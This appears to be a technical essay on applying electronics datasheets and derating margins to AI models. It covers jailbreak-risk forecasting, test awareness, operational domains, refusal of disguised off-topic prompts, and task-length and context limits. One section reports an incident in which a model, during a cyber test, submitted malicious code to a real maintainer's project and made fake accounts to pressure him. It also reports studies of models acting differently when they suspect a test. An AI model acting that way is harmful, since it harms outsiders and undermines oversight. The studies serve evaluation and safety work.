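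Q(*n*) = −(log *n* + b)/a

(They print the last step with b subtracted, but the line before it gives a plus sign.) The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)).

An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. A line through those two points gives the following forecasts.

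| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries for each, designed to extract instructions for making it. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and checked them against as many as 90,000 others, so the longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

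The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it, because it would make a developer that relied on the forecast too optimistic. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

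Most of these results concern the probability that a model produces one particular sentence, which the developer can calculate directly. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in total, and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed one half. Two later papers, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), describe more efficient ways to estimate small probabilities, which could improve the forecast's inputs.

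An oven test makes parts fail sooner by raising the stress on them. Jones and colleagues instead measured near misses on unaltered queries, much as an engineer might track the rise in a transistor's leakage current rather than wait for the transistor to fail. The oven results apply to normal use only if parts age in the same way at lower temperatures, and the forecast holds only if deployment brings more queries of the same kinds. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the kinds of queries change.

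Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can go wrong even without such a change. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and scored the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and checked it on 2,050 others, only about eight times as many. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

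They name two conditions for an accurate forecast. The highest scores have to continue along a straight line, and the test has to include the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures in use. If a dangerous kind is too rare to appear among a thousand test queries but common enough to appear among a million real ones, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast misses the dangerous one. A better formula can't fix this if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

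Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate, with a safeguard to discourage the model from becoming riskier in the process. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and typically by a factor of 3.3 on the toxic prompts. The method requires the ability to train the model, so applying it to a hosted model is up to the developer.

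### When the model recognizes the test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some models had acted against real people during a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

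In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target may use. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as though the person were part of the exercise.

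If the model had been misinformed, telling it the truth should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October study of the incident. They took the record of the original run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and summarised it, as the software had done during the original test. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. The model resumed from the altered summary, while another program without internet access simulated the results of its actions. In a separate branch, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the rules.

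| Change to the summary | Answers to direct questions | Conduct when the model resumed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No clarifications | Often wrong about the maintainer | Continued the attack |
| About four clarifications | More often than not, that an attack would be harmful and against the rules | Continued the attack |
| Sixteen clarifications | Mostly that an attack would be harmful and against the rules | Continued in all 25 runs |
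| Sixteen, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Not reported | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

The additional facts changed what Mythos 5 said about an attack but not whether it attacked. An explicit prohibition made a large difference, although with only 25 runs the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often continued it in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. For some of them, the gap between their answers and their actions narrowed or vanished when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

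When asked that question, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons didn't support the answer. In 90 per cent of its responses, it cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found no equally bad reasons for the opposite conclusion. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task, but acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect. They also relied on the model's written account of its own reasoning, which may not be accurate.

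They then built 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation and ran eight models through them several times each.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping, when it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
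| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom may not support a guaranteed maximum. The 3/*n* rule would put Opus 5.5's failure rate below 1 per cent, with no failures in 300 runs, and GPT-5.5's below 0.6 per cent, with none in 500. But the rule assumes independent runs, and these shared only 100 scenarios. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult, so it might do worse where one is easy. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it and the other newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per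 cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement in newer Claude models would hold outside a test.

A model that believes its targets are simulated may behave worse than it would among real people, and one that believes it is being checked may behave better. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may be too high as an estimate of what it would do on the real internet. But the incident is a reason not to dismiss such results, because Mythos 5 also treated a real person as simulated. Anthropic has described four earlier incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when in fact a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

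OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares tests with real use by studying how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable production use, whereas models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between test and production behavior was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

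An engineer can correct for a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, but no one can correct a test score this way if the error may be positive for one model and negative for the next. A datasheet can at least report how often the model suspected it was being tested, what it thought the test was for, and how it behaved in comparable real work. Only those with access to records of real use can supply the information about real work. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the gap between behavior in tests and in real use, and a deployer could do the same with its own logs.

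Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test whose transcripts models could not reliably distinguish from records of real deployment. Even so, after testing whether Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, AISI wrote that it couldn't rule out that test awareness had affected the results, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

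### Narrowing the domain

The best reply to this is that a datasheet doesn't have to cover every context. Texas Instruments promises nothing about its logic chip at 0.8 V. A developer or deployer could likewise state the conditions in which a model is meant to work, test it thoroughly in those conditions and promise nothing about others.

This is the purpose of an operational design domain, which Windmann and colleagues' card already uses for industrial sensors. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where a domain might limit a car to certain roads, hours and weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides a domain into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another, such as how a car's minimum turning radius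 depends on its speed.

In 2023, Khlaaf proposed extending these domains to general-purpose AI models. She argued that nobody can assess a general model's risks without a defined domain, because the model has too many possible applications. Once someone defined the domain, the task would become manageable, because developers and auditors could look for hazards within a fixed set of conditions and ask how the system might leave them.

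Experts usually write it early in development, and they may not know how all the parameters interact. In January 2026, Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, published a way to derive a domain from records of conditions that belong in it. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, such as altitude or speed. The method places a smooth bump around each point, with a height of 1 at the point that falls towards 0 with distance. For any new set of conditions x, it combines the heights α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on into one degree of membership:

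α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If two nearby records each contribute 0.6, the membership is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. Conditions count as inside the domain if their membership reaches a threshold, which the method sets using held-back records. If the user knows that certain conditions must lie outside, the method shrinks the bumps that cover them until their membership falls below the threshold.

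Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a case from aviation. It produces a boundary that software could check during operation, so an aircraft maker could have the system hand over control when it leaves the domain. But the method needs continuous parameters in which nearby points represent similar conditions. A program can turn sentences into lists of numbers and measure the distances between them, but "delete the old file" and "don't delete the old file" may end up close together. A short distance would therefore be weak evidence that the model will handle a new sentence as well as a tested one.

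A deployer can still limit things that software can count or recognize, such as message length, file type, the list of tools and, in most cases, language. The subject of a conversation is harder to check, and many deployers leave that check to the model by describing the assistant's purpose in a system prompt and telling it to refuse everything else.

### How well models keep to a purpose

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, each with a role, a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and examples of correct refusals. They then asked the assistants questions within their jobs and 3,351 factual exam questions outside them. In a second version, another model disguised each exam question as something within the assistant's job without changing what it asked. They ran the test on 20 downloadable models,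 and the table gives the English results for five.

| Model | Questions within its job answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32% | 80.42% | 35.82% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.71% | 94.22% | 18.21% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% |

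Lei and colleagues write that models missed 12.24 per cent of the plain off-topic questions on average, and that this rose to 70.72 per cent for the disguised ones. The second figure seems to be a mistake. The three models they name beside it, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, missed an average of 12.24 per cent of the plain questions and 82.96 per cent of the disguised ones. The difference is 70.72 percentage points, so the paper probably reports the increase as if it were the miss rate.

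Qwen-3 235B answers nearly all legitimate questions, but it also answers most disguised requests that it should refuse. Mistral 24B refuses most of those requests, along with more than a quarter of legitimate questions. A buyer would miss this difference if they saw only the score that combines the three rates, which is 77.77 for Qwen and 79.96 for Mistral. A datasheet should therefore give the three rates separately. It should also give them for each language, because Mistral answered only 48.95 per cent of legitimate questions in Hindi.

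Exam questions are harmless, and some deployers wouldn't mind if a booking assistant answered one. Lei and colleagues reply that a model that can't recognize an obviously irrelevant question can't be trusted with subtler rules. That seems too strong for the plain questions, since a model may answer a stray one just to be helpful. The disguised questions, however, fairly imitate what a determined user would do. Prompts that brought the model back to its assigned policy helped a good deal, with a gain of 41 per cent for Llama-3.3 70B. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so deployers of newer ones should rerun the test before relying on the figures.

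A deployer can rely much more on test results if it chooses a task in which outsiders can't influence the inputs. Suppose a company uses a model only to sort its mechanics' repair reports into ten categories, and its software rejects any answer that isn't one of the ten. Nobody is trying to trick the model, and it can't go off topic. The company can test it on 3,000 past reports chosen at random. Because these are real reports, nothing in them signals to the model that it is being tested. If the model sorts all of them correctly, the company can estimate that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. At 200 reports a day, it should then expect no more than about one mistake every five days. That estimate holds until the company buys a new kind of machine or the developer replaces the model.

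## Choosing a derating margin

Once a deployer knows roughly where a model begins to fail, it has to decide how far from that point to stay. Electronics engineers make the same decision for every part in a circuit. They use the word "derating" for running a component below its rating to lower the chance of failure, but manufacturers also use it in datasheets for an adjustment that leaves no margin.

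### The datasheet's derating and the user's

The onsemi 2N3904 has a power limit of 625 mW in air at 25 °C, which falls by 5 mW for each degree above that. At 60 °C the limit is 625 − 5 × 35 = 450 mW. At that power the junction runs 90 degrees hotter than the air and reaches its maximum of 150 °C, so 450 mW is still a maximum rating.

The user has to supply any margin. NASA's *EEE Parts Derating*, a guideline for electrical, electronic and electromechanical parts in spacecraft, gives typical limits for semiconductors of 50 per cent of rated power, 75 per cent of rated voltage and a junction temperature of 110 °C. ECSS's *Derating* (2021), the standard for European spacecraft, calls the percentage of a rating still allowed after derating a load ratio. NASA's load ratio of 75 per cent lowers the 2N3904's maximum voltage from 40 V to 30 V.

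Half of the 625 mW power rating is 312.5 mW, but in air at 60 °C that would heat the junction to 122.5 °C. NASA's temperature limit allows only 50 degrees of heating, which limits the power to 250 mW. A stricter designer could halve the 450 mW that the datasheet allows at 60 °C and get 225 mW. NASA's table doesn't specify which figure to halve, and ECSS remarks that "there are many misunderstandings about ratings vs derating". Anyone who writes a percentage into a model datasheet should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

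How much margin to leave also depends on the part and its surroundings. The US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) sets derating limits by grade of part and severity of environment. Each cell below gives NAVSEA's maximum share of rated power, share of breakdown voltage and junction temperature for a bipolar transistor such as the 2N3904.

| Grade of part | Protected | Normal | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
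| Military | 100%, 100%, 150 °C | 100%, 90%, 125 °C | 90%, 80%, 125 °C |
| Automotive or industrial | 90%, 80%, 100 °C | 80%, 75%, 85 °C | 60%, 30%, 70 °C |
| Consumer | 50%, 25%, 70 °C | 50%, 25%, 35 °C | Not allowed |

A consumer-grade 2N3904 in a protected environment at 60 °C may dissipate 50 mW, a fifth of NASA's figure and a ninth of onsemi's, although the transistor and its datasheet are the same. The Navy couldn't use the same part in a normal environment at that temperature, because the air would already be above the maximum permitted junction temperature.

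The Navy explains that non-military parts aren't designed for its 10 to 20 years of service. It applies its widest margins to the least proven parts, and a deployer could sensibly apply wider margins to a model whose developer has published few test results.

### Stress, strength and the cost of margin

ECSS explains derating with two overlapping curves, one showing how strength varies among parts of the same type and the other showing how the stress on a part varies. A part fails when its stress exceeds its strength, which can happen only where the curves overlap. The designer can shrink the overlap by lowering the stress or choosing an oversized part. Testing each part before use also reduces uncertainty about its strength.

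If both distributions are normal and independent, the chance of failure is

P = Φ(−(μ_strength − μ_stress)/√(σ²_strength + σ²_stress))

Here μ is an average, σ is a standard deviation, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The table uses an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 for both strength and stress.

| Average stress | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
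| 80 | 7.9% |
| 70 | 1.7% |
| 60 | 0.23% |
| 50 | 0.02% |
| 40 | 0.001% |

Lowering the stress from 80 to 70 prevents about six failures in every hundred parts, while lowering it from 50 to 40 prevents about two in ten thousand and may cost as much. ECSS warns that too much derating leads to oversized components, which add cost, volume and weight, so it varies some of its requirements with mission length and average temperature.

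The chance of failure depends heavily on the spread in strength. If the standard deviation of strength is 20 instead of 10, the chance of failure at a stress of 50 rises from 0.02 to 1.3 per cent, about 60 times as high. A load ratio of 50 per cent may therefore be very safe for one kind of part and much less safe for another. NASA notes that a fixed derating policy saves designers from lengthy failure-rate calculations, but someone must first gather enough failure data to set the policy. For components without such a history, ECSS tells users to consult a reliability specialist. Nearly every AI model would be in that group, since developers often replace a model within months.

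ECSS applies its load ratios to normal operation. During a fault, a part may go up to its maximum rating, unless it is meant to stop the fault from spreading. Such a part must stay within the derated limits even in the worst failure. Software that halts a runaway agent has a similar purpose, so a deployer should size it for the heaviest load the agent could create while malfunctioning.

### Derating by task length

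To derate a model in the same way, a deployer needs a load it can lower and a curve that shows how failure changes with that load. The best-known candidate for the load is task length. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring models by time horizon. A model's 50 per cent horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in March 2025, it was about 50 minutes.

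METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100 per cent for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. In terms of the task length *t* and the 50 per cent horizon *h*, the curve is

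P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Two points on the curve determine it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, (*t*/*h*)^β must equal a quarter, so β = ln 4/ln(137/25), or about 0.81. At 95 per cent, the same term must equal 1/19, so the longest allowed task is 137 × 19^(−1/0.81), or about 3.7 minutes.

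GPT-5 is now old, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are also getting harder to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The last column applies GPT-5's slope to that horizon. This is an illustration, since Claude Opus 4.6 may have a different slope.

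| Success wanted | Longest task for GPT-5 | Share of 50% horizon | Longest task with a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 100% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 18% | 2.2 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7% | 49 minutes |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes | 3% | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 0.4% | 2.6 minutes |

A load ratio of 3 per cent is far more severe than anything in NASA's or the Navy's tables. One reason is that the 50 per cent horizon isn't a rating in the electronics sense, since a transistor that failed half the time at its rated voltage would be unsellable. The other reason is that the spread is much wider. In the stress and strength example, one standard deviation of strength was a tenth of the average. On GPT-5's fitted curve, one standard deviation is a factor of about nine in task length, so a deployer has to shorten tasks far more to avoid the overlap between stress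 and strength.

### How far to trust the fitted curve

The 95 per cent figure for GPT-5 depends on the part of the curve that fits worst. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly rose. Cutting GPT-5's tasks from 25 minutes to under four would then raise its success rate very little, and a deployer who wanted 95 per cent might have to keep tasks under two minutes. The 19-minute and 2.6-minute figures in the last column also fall in this flat range, so neither is very reliable.

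METR declines to publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If errors in a test make 3 per cent of its tasks impossible, even a perfect model scores only 97 per cent.

The data are thin in other places too. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

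The human completion times used to calculate time horizons also contain error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's horizon of 3.7 minutes could then be anything from 1.6 to 8.5 minutes. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the data are much better for forecasting progress than for setting a limit on use.

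A deployer also has to measure its tasks on METR's scale. METR's professionals start each task with no knowledge of the project, as a new contractor would. A repair that takes a company's own engineer half an hour may take a new contractor two hours, and the deployer should use the longer time.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Work inside a company usually isn't like this, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in OpenAI's own research. The agents finished 46 per cent of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

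Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. In Naam's figures for matching models at 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times the in-house horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 41 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general benchmark index into task lengths. Some delegated jobs may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

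Despite those doubts, the OpenAI figures suggest a flatter curve than METR's. Raising the success rate from about half to 80 per cent meant shortening tasks from between two and four hours to 12 minutes, a factor of at least ten. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the factor was 5.5. A deployer who derated from METR's curve would leave too little margin for work of this kind.

The kind of task may matter more than its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). METR's results show a similar division among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate is therefore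 a poor guide to any one task. A deployer that can identify in advance the tasks the model always fails gains far more by excluding them than by shortening every task.

### Splitting long jobs

Splitting a long job into short tasks can make it less likely to succeed. Suppose a deployer divides a 137-minute job, which GPT-5 would complete 50 per cent of the time, into 37 pieces of 3.7 minutes, each with a 95 per cent chance of success. If every piece has to be right and the pieces fail independently, the whole job succeeds 0.95³⁷ of the time, or about 15 per cent. METR also chooses tasks that nobody can easily split into independent parts, so many real jobs of that length wouldn't divide so neatly.

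Splitting a job helps only if someone checks each piece and has the model redo the bad ones. Derating a model costs money because of this checking. An eight-hour job makes about 130 pieces of 3.7 minutes, and at one minute per check a person would spend more than two hours checking them.

A second copy of the model would be a cheaper checker, but Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point to experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If a worker and a checker each fail 5 per cent of the time independently, both fail on one piece in 400. If they always fail on the same pieces, both fail on one in 20. (Dependence has the opposite effect on the 37 pieces, where failures that cluster in a few jobs leave more of the other jobs intact.)

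Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the work to a person. A deployer that adopts this definition has to record these handovers separately, because otherwise an agent that hands over every task would score 100 per cent.

The safest source for a task-length limit is the deployer's own record of past jobs. The deployer can group these jobs by length and kind, run the model on them, and allow it to do only the groups in which it performs well enough. Under the 3/*n* rule, a group needs about 60 jobs without a failure to support a claim of a 95 per cent success rate. That is over four times as many as METR had in the whole range from one to four hours.

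### Usable context length

Input length is easier to derate because software can count tokens before the model starts. The deployer needs to know the usable length, which is the longest input at which the model still reaches a score the tester chose. This length may be well below the advertised maximum.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on tasks such as finding and counting items scattered through long texts, and doubled the length from one test to the next. To pass, a model had to score at least 85.6 per cent, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on texts of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo had an advertised length of 128,000 tokens but passed only up to 64,000, a load ratio of 50 per cent.

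*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) made the search harder by removing shared words between the question and the passage that answers it. For example, the text might say that someone lives beside the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. The passing score was 85 per cent of the model's own score on short texts. GPT-4o, also advertised at 128,000 tokens, passed only up to 8,000, or 6 per cent of the advertised length. Its score fell from 99.3 per cent on short texts to 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens.

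These models are long out of date, so their percentages don't belong in a datasheet for a current one. But the gap between 50 and 6 per cent is too large to be explained by the difference between two GPT-4 models. Most of it probably comes from the tasks and the pass marks, so a single figure for usable length would mislead. A developer could instead publish scores at each doubling of length for a few named tasks, including one without matching words. A deployer can also test the model by placing known facts at various depths in its own documents and asking about them. If answers stay accurate up to 100,000 tokens and then worsen, the deployer might set the limit at 70,000 and have its software refuse or split anything longer.

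### Reliability apart from accuracy

Horizons and context scores both measure how often a model succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., February 2026) measures how dependably a model behaves. It takes four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and defines twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the measures compare |
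|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure across repeated runs; the kinds of action taken; the order of actions; the cost in time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether it is higher for successes than for failures; a score that combines the two |
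| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the breaches are |

One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate over several runs of a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that fails every task on every run is therefore perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

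Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general office-style tasks that require web searches and work with files. Tau-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model did every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tests with five rewordings of each request, with tool failures injected at a rate of 20 per cent, and with altered data formats. They set temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so most of the variation came from the computers rather than deliberate randomness.

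Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time. Surprisingly, they coped well with broken tools, though many had trouble when the same request was reworded. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

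Several of these results limit what derating can do. On GAIA, which grades its tasks by difficulty, robustness didn't vary systematically with difficulty. Consistency rose on harder tasks for some models and fell for others. A deployer who keeps to easy tasks will therefore get more right answers, but the agent won't necessarily be less sensitive to wording.

ECSS's other remedy, using an oversized part, applies only partly to AI models. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so it varies more from run to run.

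A deployer can also leave margin by accepting an agent's answer only when the agent is confident enough, and sending the rest to a person. This works only if the agent tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to separate successes from failures improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A deployer has to test this ability on its own tasks before relying on a confidence threshold.

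The evidence is limited because it includes only 26 customer-service tasks, uses a single agent program for each benchmark, and relies on a language model to judge breaches. The trend across 15 models is more convincing than the rank of any one model. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without review, since an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when left unattended. The Navy's distinction between protected and severe environments follows the same logic.

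### Safety buffers

Developers keep a different kind of margin for dangerous capabilities. Their frontier safety frameworks, the published plans for handling more dangerous models, set thresholds at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model can become more capable between tests, so the developer needs a warning before the model reaches the threshold.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, measured growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and to aim for a sixfold buffer between the alarm and the threshold. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective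 compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with early-warning tests designed to trigger before a model reached the threshold.

The arithmetic is sound if ability grows smoothly with compute. But nobody can convert a sixfold difference in compute into a difference in danger, and better tools or prompts can make a model more capable without further training. In May 2025 Anthropic left a margin it didn't quantify when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for needing them, but it could no longer clearly rule that out.

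Even a rough margin is hard to judge when a threshold has no measured value. Mowshowitz asked what result would have put Claude Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's upper biology threshold, which was in effect a request for a maximum rating. Without that value, an outsider can't tell whether the margin has shrunk by a tenth or almost disappeared.

### Where a margin helps

Derating works when lowering some load steadily reduces the failure rate and the user can control that load. Some quantities that a deployer might limit meet both conditions, but others don't correspond to a load that can be lowered.

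| Quantity | Can the deployer lower it? | Effect of a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Actions between human checks | Yes | Fewer mistakes accumulate before someone looks |
| Input length | Yes | Usually helps, by an amount that depends on the task |
| Task length | Yes, after estimating it | Helps over hours; may do little between 2 and 30 minutes |
| Spending limit | Yes | Reduces the loss from a failure, not its likelihood |
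| Kind of task | It can exclude a kind, not lower it | None; allow or forbid each kind |
| Wording of requests | Only if it writes them | None; test rewordings or use a fixed form |
| Attempts by hostile users | Partly, by limiting access | Slows an attacker, who may need only one success |

Wording is the clearest example of an input that can't be derated, because it has no numerical scale. An engineer who is unsure about a transistor can lower the voltage, but a deployer whose agent understands "cancel my subscription" and misreads "end my plan" has to find the fault by testing, or replace the free text with a button.

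A regulator measures voltage directly, but someone has to estimate task length, the time a job would take a person, before the job is done. A hurried employee can call a three-hour job a 40-minute one. A deployer that wants its software to enforce the margin would do better to cap something the software can count, such as the agent's actions or tokens, at the level its successful 40-minute jobs have needed.

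## Deploying outside the stated limits

Sometimes no available part is rated for the conditions it must work in. Oil companies, for example, drill with small, advanced communication electronics in rock so hot that the electronics can't be cooled, yet such parts are often sold only in a commercial grade specified for 0 to 70 °C. Engineers may then use uprating, which means assessing whether a part can be used outside the manufacturer's specified range. According to Electronics Cooling, the Boeing 777's avionics contain many uprated parts.

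A deployer that wants to use a model in a way its developer never tested has a similar problem, but usually knows much less about the product.
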